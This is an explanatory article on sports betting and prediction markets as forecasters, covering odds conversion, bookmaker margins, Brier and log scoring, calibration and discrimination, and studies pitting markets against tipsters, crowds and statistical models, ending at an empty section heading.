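# What Sports Betting Markets Show About Forecasting AI

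## How does a betting price become a probability, and how is it scored?

Every betting price implies a probability. For example, a bet that returns ten times the stake is worth making only if the chance of winning is better than one in ten. The result is usually known within days. Bettors and bookmakers have repeated this process so many times that sports betting offers the largest record of priced forecasts anyone can check against outcomes.

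Prediction markets apply the same idea beyond sport. People trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In 1988 the University of Iowa ran an early, related market in which people traded on vote shares in the US presidential election. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now cover a much wider range of events, and forecasters ask similar questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company's model will lead a ranking, when a capability will arrive, or whether an incident will happen. The record on AI is far shorter than the record on sport, so it matters how much of the sports evidence carries over. Any such comparison requires a way to convert a price into a probability and a way to score that probability once the outcome is known.

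### Three ways to price a bet

A bookmaker sells bets at fixed odds, which means a bettor keeps the odds that applied when the bet was placed, even if the price moves before the match. Decimal odds give the total payout on a stake of 1, including the stake itself. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) gives the bookmaker's rule as D = (1 − m)/p, where D is the decimal odds, p is the bookmaker's estimate of the probability, and m is the margin, the share of each stake that the bookmaker expects to keep. For an event with a 50 percent chance, fair odds are 2.00, and a bookmaker who wants a 5 percent margin offers 1.90.

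A bookmaker's odds are partly a forecast and partly a commercial decision. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, argue that bookmakers maximise profit like other firms and set prices taking into account how price-sensitive their customers are. They reject the view, found in many descriptions of the trade, that bookmakers adjust their odds until they earn the same amount whoever wins. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, also found that bookmakers adjust their announced prices little and take large positions of their own on the outcome.

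In a pari-mutuel pool, the traditional system at American racetracks, the bets set the odds. The operator collects all the stakes, removes a percentage (the "take") and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10 percent take, which leaves $900 to pay out. If bettors put $450 on the winning horse, each dollar bet on it returns $2, and if they put $600 on it, each returns $1.50. Once the take is removed, a horse's implied probability is its share of the money. A horse that attracts 45 percent of the stakes therefore has an implied probability of 45 percent, which may not match its real chance of winning.

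A betting exchange matches customers who want opposite sides of the same bet. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a match between Germany and Italy on Betfair, the largest such exchange. Jim bets £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3, and Alice puts up £3.30 against Italy. Betfair holds the £4.30 and pays it to Jim if Italy win or to Alice if they do not, minus a commission of about 2 percent of the winnings. Alice is called the maker of the trade because she posted the offer, and Jim is the taker because he accepted it. Exchanges are usually cheaper than bookmakers. For England against Serbia in November 2025, *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) calculates a margin of 1.6 percent on Betfair after commission, compared with 4.7 to 8.5 percent at bookmakers.

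Kalshi and Polymarket work much like Betfair but quote prices in cents. A contract that costs 32 cents and pays $1 is a bet at decimal odds of 1/0.32, or about 3.13. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi market from May 2025 on the US inflation figure for April. A Yes contract on monthly inflation above 0.3 percent cost 32 cents, and the matching No contract cost 72 cents. Buying both would cost $1.04 for a certain payout of $1. The extra 4 cents are the gap between the 32-cent asking price for Yes and the highest bid for it, 28 cents, which set the price of No at 72 cents. Through April 2025 Kalshi also charged takers a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, which comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract before rounding.

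This means there is no single market probability, even at one moment on one exchange. Kalshi shows the last traded price as a percentage, which was 28 percent for the inflation contract. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, or the last traded price if the two are more than 10 cents apart. Under that rule, the inflation contract would have been shown at 30 percent, although buying Yes immediately cost 32 cents. Differences of this size are harmless for many purposes, but they matter when someone claims that a model beat the market by a point or two.

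Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) note in *Prediction Markets* that a price can be read as an exact probability only if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average gain and not about how much it varies. They consider this assumption reasonable because the sums at stake are typically small. They also point out that a set of contracts with different thresholds, such as inflation above 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percent, reveals nearly a whole probability distribution.

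### Removing the bookmaker's margin

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.80 on one tennis player and 2.10 on the opponent. The conversion starts from the inverse of each:

- 1/1.80 = 55.6 percent
- 1/2.10 = 47.6 percent

One of the two players must win, so the true probabilities add up to 100 percent. The raw figures add up to 103.2 percent, and the excess 3.2 percent is called the overround. (Whelan and much of the betting trade use the word for the whole sum, 1.032.) The usual correction, proportional scaling, divides each raw figure by the sum, which gives implied probabilities of 53.8 percent for the favorite and 46.2 percent for the opponent.

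The overround is larger than the bookmaker's margin, which is one minus the inverse of the sum, here 1 − 1/1.032, or 3.1 percent. The difference is small here but grows with the overround. Whelan points out in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin* that a sum of 1.5, which is an overround of 50 percent, means a margin of 33 percent.

Proportional scaling assumes that the bookmaker has applied the same margin to both players. Every bet on the event would then have the same expected return, a condition economists call "strong efficiency." In practice, bets on unlikely outcomes tend to carry a larger margin, so other conversion methods assign longshots a lower probability than proportional scaling does. The power method, for example, raises both raw figures to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 100 percent. In the tennis example, it gives 54.0 and 46.0 percent. *Forecast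 Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared several methods on 90,014 football matches and found that the alternatives beat proportional scaling at all five bookmakers, though by very little.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in a weather journal. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 53.8 percent forecast for the tennis favorite scores (1 − 0.538)², or about 0.21, if the favorite wins, and 0.538², or about 0.29, if the favorite loses. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Some authors add up the squared errors over every possible outcome,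 which doubles the score for a two-way event, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

The square root of the Brier score is the root mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the probabilities. A Brier score of 0.25, for example, gives an error of 0.50. This error measures how far the forecasts were from the outcomes, which can only be 0 or 1, so an error of 0.50 does not mean that the forecasts were 50 points away from the right probability.

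A useful property of the Brier score is that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by shading what they believe. Say the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when q equals p. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives this term as the Brier score's "divergence". The second term does not depend on the forecast. For an event with a 60 percent chance, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 80 percent raises it to 0.28, and a forecast of 100 percent raises it to 0.40.

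Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the honest 60 percent forecast has an expected error of 0.48 and a claim of certainty has one of 0.40, so exaggerating lowers the expected error. Counting correct picks is not strictly proper either. As *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains, that score depends only on which side of 50 percent the forecast falls on, so a forecaster who says 51 percent gets the same credit as one who says 99.

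The term p(1 − p) is irreducible noise, the part of the score that comes from chance in the event itself. Someone who knows that an event has exactly a 60 percent chance will score 0.16 when it happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecaster can improve on that average only with new information that changes the probability. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on the same events, only 0.01 worse, and it takes many results to distinguish so small a gap from luck. For events with a 90 percent chance, the best possible average is 0.09. A Brier score therefore means little without knowing how predictable the events were, since 0.20 might be excellent for games between evenly matched teams and poor for a list of questions on which the answer was nearly always no.

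The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the other strictly proper rule in wide use. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The tennis forecast scores 0.62 if the favorite wins and 0.77 if the favorite loses, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.69. The main practical difference from the Brier score is that log loss punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99 percent to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log penalty of 4.6. The log penalty has no upper limit, so a single wrong forecast of 100 percent makes a forecaster's average score infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

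Log loss also gives a sense of how noisy sport is. In Goto and colleagues' football data, the bookmakers' converted odds had a log loss of about 1.00, while giving one third each to a home win, a draw and an away win would score 1.10. The odds clearly contain information, but most of the uncertainty remained at kickoff. We don't know how much of it a better forecaster could have removed, because nobody observes the true probabilities. The choice of conversion method matters little for such matches. In the same data, the largest gain over proportional scaling was 0.0013, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual result by about an eighth of one percent of its value.

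### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, the home team should win about 70 percent of the matches in which the forecaster gives it a 70 percent chance. Even someone who knows only the long-run average can achieve this. Discrimination is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not.

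In an invented league, the home team has an 80 percent chance of winning in half the matches and a 40 percent chance in the other half, so home teams win 60 percent of matches overall. Ana gives the home team a 60 percent chance every time. Ben knows the true chance for each match. Cleo can tell the two kinds of match apart as well as Ben can, but she overstates her confidence.

| Forecaster | Stated chances | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Expected Brier score |
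|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% always | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 90% or 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The columns fit together through a formula that goes back to work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973: the Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall average, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Ana is perfectly calibrated and Cleo is not, yet Cleo's forecasts are better. (Meteorologists often call discrimination "resolution". On prediction markets, resolution means something unrelated, the ruling on whether the event happened.)

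A study that reports only calibration can therefore mislead. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) documents a case involving seven image classifiers, AI systems that assign probabilities to the possible labels of a picture. On a set of images with ten possible labels, a popular method of adjusting those probabilities cut the average miscalibration by about six-sevenths. But it also reduced discrimination so much that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrongly labelled images rose from 4.9 to 11.0 percent. Similarly, a market operator may advertise that its 70 percent contracts pay off 70 percent of the time. That record rules out systematic over- or underpricing at that level, but it doesn't show whether the market's prices predict outcomes better than the average rate would.

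### Accurate prices and unbeatable prices

Betting odds can be inaccurate even when no one can profit from betting against them. It is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy that hardly anyone gets rich that way, though people often cite this in defense of the odds. A bet makes money on average only if its chance of winning exceeds the inverse of the decimal odds. In the tennis example, backing the favorite at 1.80 is profitable if the favorite's true chance is above 55.6 percent. Backing the opponent at 2.10 is profitable if the opponent's chance is above 47.6 percent, meaning the favorite's is below 52.4 percent. If the favorite's chance is between 52.4 and 55.6 percent, neither bet is profitable. At 55 percent, for example, the implied probability of 53.8 percent is wrong, but a bettor who knows the true chance still loses an average of 1 cent per dollar on the favorite and 5.5 cents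 on the opponent.

The width of this protected band depends on the margin. American bookmakers commonly ask bettors to risk $110 to win $100 on either side of a point spread, a handicap that makes a match close to even. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, calculates that such a bet must win more than 52.4 percent of the time to be profitable, so neither side is worth betting on if its true chance is between 47.6 and 52.4 percent. Longshots can have much more protection. In the England match, the odds on Serbia were about 10.25 at the average bookmaker and about 13.7 on Betfair after commission. A bettor with good reason to give Serbia a 9 percent chance would expect to gain 23 cents per dollar staked on Betfair and lose 8 cents at the average bookmaker.

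Bookmakers also protect themselves by limiting how much customers may stake, based on their betting history. Whelan notes that an exchange has no such motive, because winners collect their money from other customers. Because of these limits, a bookmaker's price can stay wrong even when some people know it is wrong and the error is larger than the margin.

In *How Do Markets Function?* (2003), an earlier version of the 2004 article, Levitt concluded that American football bookmakers set distorted prices to raise their profits, but he found little evidence of bettors who could systematically beat them. A statistical model whose probabilities are slightly closer to the truth than the bookmaker's will earn a better Brier score over enough matches, but it can still lose money betting if its advantage is smaller than the bookmaker's margin.

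## Do betting markets beat pundits and fans?

Whether betting markets beat human forecasters depends on which forecasters they are compared with. Sports provide strong evidence that markets are more accurate than a typical pundit. Markets have also beaten the average of many people's forecasts, but by a small margin, and a few individuals can finish a season ahead of the market.

### A contest against 1,947 people

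Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, collected prices for 208 National Football League (NFL) games in fall 2003 from two exchanges, TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. For each game, they entered each exchange's last trade price before noon on game day as a forecast in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest. The 1,947 human contestants, many of them self-declared experts, had to give a probability for each game by the same deadline. The contest scored forecasts with a rescaled Brier score.

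| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Brier score | Rank after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.467 | 0.218 | 11th |
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.468 | 0.219 | 12th |
| Average of the contestants' forecasts | 0.476 | 0.227 | 39th |

The error of 0.476 is for a single forecast made by averaging all contestants' probabilities for each game. That forecast ranked above about 98 percent of contestants, and the markets ranked above more than 99 percent. Most contestants would therefore have been more accurate if they had copied the TradeSports price each week instead of relying on their own judgment.

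The markets' lead over the averaged forecast was much smaller. Always answering 50 percent would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and the average improved on that by about three quarters as much as the markets did. NewsFutures's lead over the average was statistically significant by the usual 95 percent standard, at 99.0 percent, but TradeSports's lead fell just short, at 91.9 percent.

Ten people were ahead of both markets after 14 weeks. By the end of the season, seven weeks later, NewsFutures had risen to 6th and TradeSports to 8th, which left five people ahead of both. Those five may have known something that market prices didn't reflect, but a few of the nearly 2,000 contestants would probably have finished ahead by luck alone, and one season's ranking isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anyone who wanted to follow the best forecaster would have needed to identify that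 person in September.

### Why real money made no difference

In this contest, traders who risked their own money did not forecast better than those who used play money, although economists commonly expected that they would. Prices for the same game differed by 3.4 percentage points on average between the two exchanges, but their errors were almost identical. Favorites on TradeSports, the real-money exchange, had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9 percent of the time, while favorites on NewsFutures had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8 percent.

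Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information and encourages them to bet more when they are confident. But it also gives wealthy traders more influence over the price, and their wealth may come from an inheritance or from skills unrelated to football. On NewsFutures, traders could become rich only by being right. Some had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, so the most influential traders were those with good records. Traders also had an incentive to do well, because the richest could bid for a few real prizes each month.

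The NFL was an easy test for play money because newspapers and television had already examined every team, and large betting markets published their odds. The researchers doubt that both exchanges simply copied those odds, since their prices differed. But traders who started from the published odds and adjusted them would also produce differences of a few points. The tie between the exchanges is good evidence that traders can weigh public information without risking money, but much weaker evidence about subjects where someone must first spend time or money to find the information.

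### Newspaper tipsters and website users

Most comparisons in football use a cruder measure, the share of matches for which a forecaster picked the right result. A match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, so random picks are right about a third of the time. Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports Forecasting*, compared three sources of forecasts for the top German league from 1999 to 2002: a play-money prediction market, the odds of the state-run bookmaker Oddset, and the tips in the newspaper *Sport Bild*. Reade (2014), in *Information and Predictability*, compared prices from 58 bookmakers and three exchanges with tips posted by users of the odds-comparison website Oddsportal. He used 7,622 matches in the top five English leagues between 2011 and 2014, and counted the outcome with the most tips as the users' joint forecast.

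| League | Market or exchange | Bookmakers | Tipsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Bundesliga | 54.3% | 53.7% | 42.6% |
| English Premier League | 55.9% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Championship | 45.4% | 45.3% | 43.5% |
| League One | 46.9% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| League Two | 44.3% | 43.9% | 40.2% |
| Conference Premier | 49.1% | 49.2% | 46.2% |

The tipsters were the least accurate in every league, while the markets and bookmakers were almost equally accurate. The newspaper's tips look especially poor in the German data, which cover the 678 matches that all three sources forecast. Always picking the home team would have been right in 50.9 percent of those matches, well ahead of the tips and only about 3 points behind the market and the odds. This may be partly because a column that always named the obvious winner, though more accurate, would not be worth reading.

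British newspaper tipsters had a similar record. Forrest and Simmons (2000) studied three newspapers that forecast matches in all four English professional divisions. Reade reports that the tipsters did better than random picks but failed to use readily available information, and only one of the three seemed to have any private information. Combining the three tipsters' forecasts gave better results than using any one of them alone.

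The Oddsportal users came much closer to the odds than the German newspaper did, as one would expect from a group forecast. They may also have been at a disadvantage, because Reade used prices from just before kickoff and users could post their tips earlier.

Reade also scored the users by treating the share of tips for each outcome as its probability, which made them look much worse. For home wins in the Premier League, their average squared error was 0.242, compared with 0.206 for the bookmakers. That comparison is unfair to the users. If 100 people all think the home team has a 60 percent chance of winning, all 100 will tip it, and the share will be 100 percent. Few people tip draws, because a draw is rarely the most likely result, so the users' shares for draws were 9 to 13 percentage points too low.

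However, when the errors are averaged without being squared, the users beat both the exchanges and the bookmakers on home wins in all five leagues. Absolute error favors forecasts that are more extreme than the true probabilities, and vote shares tend to be much more extreme.

### Experts against their own majority

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, compared individual experts with several ways of combining opinions. They collected the picks of 94 media experts for the 256 regular-season games of 2017–18. Each week they also paid 100 people $1 each to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate what percentage of other people would agree with them.

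The last question was needed for the "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017. It chooses the answer that more people give than the group expected. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. In the original data, 68 percent of people wrongly answered yes. Those people mostly expected others to agree, and many who knew the right answer expected to be in the minority, so the expected share of yes answers was 89 percent. Because fewer people answered yes than the group expected, the method correctly chooses no.

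On the football games, the surprisingly popular method picked 174 winners. The media experts' majority vote picked 172.5, with a tie counting as half a game. Most individual experts picked between 155 and 175. Of the 94 experts, five did better than the method, two matched it and 87 did worse.

The method's lead of one and a half games over the expert majority is too small to mean much. It also depended on the researchers' decision, made after looking at the data, to use only the participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable," an average of 18 people a week. With all 100 participants, the method did much worse than the expert majority. Lee and colleagues call their results exploratory and say they need replication.

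The plain majority's record is more informative. It beat nearly all of the experts whose picks went into it, much as the averaged forecast did in the 2003 contest. The comparison didn't include a betting market, so it doesn't show whether the experts' majority could match one. The majority was right in 67 percent of games, and favorites on the two exchanges won 66 or 67 percent of theirs in 2003, but these figures are hard to compare because some seasons have more upsets than others.

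A few experts still beat the majority. Even so, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) concluded from a mathematical analysis in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a weighted average of the group's judgments is almost always preferable to relying on the best member alone, unless one can identify that member with certainty. They also found that the most useful person to add to a group is often someone whose errors differ from everyone else's, even if that person is less skilled than the other candidates.

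### When a crowd errs together

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes. Before the 2015 NFL season, for example, fans predicted too many wins for teams they liked and too few for teams they disliked. Averaging the predictions of many teams' fans cancels some of that bias, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, set out to produce such a mistake. Over a full season, they had NFL fans bet more than $20,000 on games against point spreads. A bet on the favorite won only if the favorite won by more than the spread. The researchers deliberately made the spreads too large, so underdogs were the better bet. According to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans chose favorites 89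 percent of the time. Warning fans that the spreads had been increased lowered the figure only to 83 percent. The bias also grew over the season, even though the fans could see their results.

This happens because people start with an easier question. They first decide which team will win, usually the favorite, and then adjust too little for the spread. In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons describes a later example, a contest at the Wharton business school in which participants made 239 predictions against real Las Vegas spreads. All of his competitors picked significantly more favorites than underdogs, although favorites do not beat the spread more often. Simmons won by following a statistical model for every pick.

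When Simmons and colleagues asked fans to estimate the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side of the spread, the fans' predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans evidently had useful knowledge about the teams, but the betting format had kept them from using it.

Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and concluded that the crowd was wise under every condition, which looks like the opposite of the original conclusion. They agree that the fans were biased and that the crowd was not particularly accurate, but they call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than a member chosen at random. This is a low bar, because a simple average's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. Averaging removes the scatter between predictions but leaves their shared error. Suppose a favorite wins by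 3 points and three fans had predicted margins of 6, 9 and 12. Their average of 9 is 6 points off, but the crowd still counts as wise because its squared error is 36 and the individual squared errors average 42.

Majority votes offer no such guarantee, because they can make a shared error worse. Suppose the inflated spreads give favorites only a 40 percent chance of covering (winning by more than the spread), and each fan picks the favorite 80 percent of the time. The typical fan will be right in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44 percent of games. In a large crowd, the majority will pick the favorite almost every time and be right in only about 40 percent of games.

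The fans in this experiment could not move the spreads, so the experiment tested a crowd's choices rather than a market's prices. In a real market, an error shared by the public may not affect the price. Dmochowski examined bets on 1,139 Major League Baseball games at a large North American bookmaker. The public's share of bets on the favorite was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than the favorite's implied probability. But he found no sign that the bookmaker had tilted its prices in the same direction, and his data rule out a tilt of more than about 3.7 points. When the home team's share of bets changed by one point, the price then changed by at most 0.01 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

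Bookmakers sometimes exploit the public's mistakes, however, as Levitt concluded about American football. An exchange has no bookmaker to hold the price steady, so correcting a popular error depends on better-informed traders betting enough money against it.

### What tipsters add to the odds

A forecaster who is less accurate than the odds can still have information that would improve them. A local reporter, for example, may misjudge most matches but occasionally hear about an injury before the bookmakers do. Researchers look for such knowledge in a group of tipsters by testing whether the tips and the odds together predict results better than the odds alone.

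Spann and Skiera tested combinations of forecasts only on matches where the sources agreed. Combining tips with the odds raised the share of correct picks from 53.7 to 56.5 percent, which is sometimes cited as evidence that tips help. When the prediction market, the odds and the tipsters all had to agree, 380 of the 678 matches remained, and 57.1 percent of the picks were right. Those matches probably had clearer favorites, so the success rate could have risen even if the tipsters knew nothing new. The published figures imply that on the other 298 matches the odds were right about 49 percent of the time and the tipsters about 24 percent, so a reader choosing between them should have followed the odds.

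*The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2018) provides much better evidence. Brown and Reade collected every tip that 4,995 randomly chosen Oddsportal users posted between 2012 and 2017, across 22 sports, and analyzed 310,127 bets. When a majority of users tipped an outcome, it was 1.6 percentage points more likely to happen than the odds alone implied. Users of the same website had lost to the bookmakers in Reade's earlier study.

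The advantage was just large enough to overcome the bookmakers' margin. Backing every outcome in the data at average odds would have lost 2.3 percent. Backing only those with majority support, where at least two users had posted a tip, would have earned 1.3 percent on 68,339 bets. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the profit is unlikely to be luck alone. But nobody placed these bets, and bookmakers often limit customers who win. The tips also improved accuracy very little. In a model fitted to the first half of the period and tested on the second, including them reduced the average squared error from 0.20506 to 0.20500.

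Oddsportal users' tips may have been useful because the site ranks users by the return their tips would have earned. Users gain little from naming obvious winners at fair odds, so they have a reason to look for wrong odds and to rely on what they know that others don't. Individual tips may then be poor, but combining them cancels many of the errors without counting the same public information repeatedly.

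Brown and Reade found no benefit from following only the users with the most experience or the best past returns. Following those groups would have returned 0.8 and 1.1 percent, slightly less than following the full crowd, but the differences were not statistically significant. The average event attracted only about three tips from the sampled users, and more than half attracted just one. Users could see earlier tips before posting their own, so some may have copied each other. Brown and Reade suggest that hiding the tips might improve the combined forecast.

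Amateur opinion does not always improve on betting prices. Brown and Reade cite a 2011 study by Herzog and Hertwig in which predictions from people without specialist knowledge did not. They also cite Peeters (2018), who found that estimates of football players' transfer values by users of a specialist website could produce sizeable betting returns. The results may differ because people on specialist websites have chosen to follow the sport closely, while the people in the 2011 study had not.

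Pundits who predict exact scores, as the former international footballer Mark Lawrenson did for the BBC for over a decade, face a harder task. The most common score, 1–1, occurs in only about 11 percent of matches, so even a perfect forecaster would usually be wrong. *Evaluating Strange Forecasts* (Reade, Singleton and Brown, 2020) compared score predictions made for competitions with the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds and by a statistical model of Premier League matches. The probabilities were generally more informative, but the score predictions helped predict some of the errors in the probabilities, and the paper concluded that combining the two would probably work best.

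## Do statistical models or AI forecasters beat the market?

Simple statistical models come close to betting markets in accuracy but rarely beat them. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the market on sport, although most of them were given the market's prices or could look them up.

### A formula with three inputs

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how much more accurate prediction markets were than other methods, while most early studies had asked whether they were more accurate at all. It used data on more than 7,000 NFL games to compare two betting markets (Las Vegas and TradeSports), two polls and two statistical models.

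The first model gave the home team a 58 percent chance in every game, because home teams had won 58 percent of games over 31 years. The second, the win-loss model, adjusted that figure for the teams' recent records:

probability that the home team wins = b + (RA − RB)/2

Here b is 0.58, RA is the share of the home team's last 16 games that it won, and RB is the same share for the visitors. If the home team won 10 of its last 16 and the visitors won 6 of theirs, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or about 70 percent.

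The formula averages two rough estimates. A team that wins half its games overall wins about 58 percent of its home games (b), so a home team with an overall win rate of RA should win about b + (RA − ½) of its home games. By the same reasoning, visitors with an overall win rate of RB should lose about b − (RB − ½) of their away games. The model does not account for injuries, quarterbacks or the strength of past opponents.

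For one of the polls, Goel and colleagues asked 100 people a week on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to give probabilities for the 2008 season's games. They paid three cents per prediction, accurate or not, and averaged the answers of people who said they were confident. The other poll averaged 1.4 million predictions for 2,017 games from 2000 to 2007, made in Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes.

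| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports market | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports contest | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mechanical Turk poll | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Home team always 58% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

(All three measures are on the same scale as the probabilities, so calibration error and discrimination are square roots of the quantities in Murphy's formula.)

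The Mechanical Turk workers could tell strong teams from weak ones about as well as the markets could, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The win-loss model was as well calibrated as Las Vegas but worse at separating likely winners from likely losers.

Goel and colleagues also converted each forecast into a predicted winning margin. The markets' predictions had a root mean squared error of 13.3 points. The contest average's error was 0.1 points (1 percent) higher, and the win-loss model's was 0.4 points (3 percent) higher. Always predicting the average home advantage gave an error of 14.5 points.

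These percentages make the market's lead look smaller than it is, because most of the 13.3 points comes from chance, which no forecaster could have removed. A more informative comparison is how much each method reduced squared error from the home-advantage baseline. The win-loss model achieved about two thirds of the market's reduction, and the contest average achieved about nine tenths. The information in the market's forecasts beyond home advantage and recent records therefore reduced squared error by about half as much as the records did.

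NFL rules such as salary caps keep most games close, and the market might do better when the teams are unequal. Goel and colleagues tested this on games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 and a team that had lost at least 9. In these games, the baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, while the error was 13.5 for the win-loss model, 13.2 for Las Vegas and 13.0 for TradeSports.

Baseball gave a similar result, even though statisticians have studied it more closely than almost any other sport. Over 19,633 major league games, the Las Vegas market and the win-loss model both had an error of 0.49, while a forecast that always gave the home team its average 54 percent chance of winning had an error of 0.50. The market's discrimination was slightly better than the model's, at 0.09 compared with 0.07.

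Sports leagues try to make results hard to predict, which might hide a forecaster's skill. Film studios don't, so Goel and colleagues also examined forecasts of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films. They compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with a model that used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it. The market's typical error was a factor of about 1.9, and the model's was a factor of 2.0. Predicting the average revenue for every film gave an error of almost a factor of 7. Film revenue was therefore much more predictable than sports results, but a model using two easily available numbers was still nearly as accurate as the market.

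Goel and colleagues accept that an advantage of a few percent can be worth a lot to someone who bets or trades constantly, but doubt that it would change many business or policy decisions. They did not compare what the methods cost. They also note that markets may react faster to news. In the 1996 presidential race, for example, the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes after he scheduled a press conference.

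### Bookmakers against a more detailed model

Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odd-setters as forecasters*, tested a model that went well beyond three inputs to include a large number of measurable influences on the result. Across nearly 10,000 English football matches, it did not outperform the bookmakers' published odds.

The odds also became more accurate over the five years of the study. Competition between bookmakers was intensifying, so mispriced odds probably cost them more. The timing doesn't prove that competition caused the improvement, but if it did, that would help explain why bookmakers did so much better than newspaper tipsters, who lose nothing when they are wrong. Forrest and colleagues say their findings challenge the common view that statistical models forecast better than experts.

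Adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the bookmakers evidently had information that the model lacked. The model could still have reduced a bettor's losses. Betting indiscriminately would have lost about 12 percent over the five seasons, while backing the best-value outcome in each match, according to the model, would have lost only 0.2 percent.

### Does the model add anything to the odds?

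Economists use a forecast-encompassing test to find out whether a model, like some tipsters, has information that the odds lack. For each match, they calculate the error in the odds, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the implied probability, and check whether the model's probability helps to predict that error. They then check whether the odds help to predict the model's errors. The model encompasses the odds if it helps to predict their errors but they don't help to predict its errors. If each helps to predict the other's errors, a weighted combination should be more accurate than either alone.

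*Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* (Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams, 2020) applied this test to exact scores in 760 matches from 2016 to 2018. Its model treats each team's goals as a random count whose average depends on factors such as both teams' strength and recent form. The model encompassed the bookmakers' odds. It strongly predicted the odds' errors, with a t-statistic of 8.77, but the t-statistic for the odds predicting the model's errors was 1.80, well below the 3.8 that the researchers required.

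That doesn't necessarily mean the model knew more about the teams. The odds consistently overstated the chance of rare scores such as 4–4, and nearly any sensible model could predict those errors. The test also used 61,560 possible scores from only 760 matches, and scores from the same match are not independent evidence.

The model's advantage did not produce a profit. Bookmakers' odds on exact scores had an average overround of about 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for match results. Betting on the model's predicted score in every match lost money in both seasons, and lost more than 25 percent in the second.

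Bets on match results did better, but this is weak evidence of skill. Reade and colleagues found that backing the model's most likely result at the best available odds would have gained 12.7 percent in the first season and lost 0.2 percent in the second, an average gain of about 6 percent. Backing the home team every time would have gained 9.8 percent.

### Machine learning and fading profits

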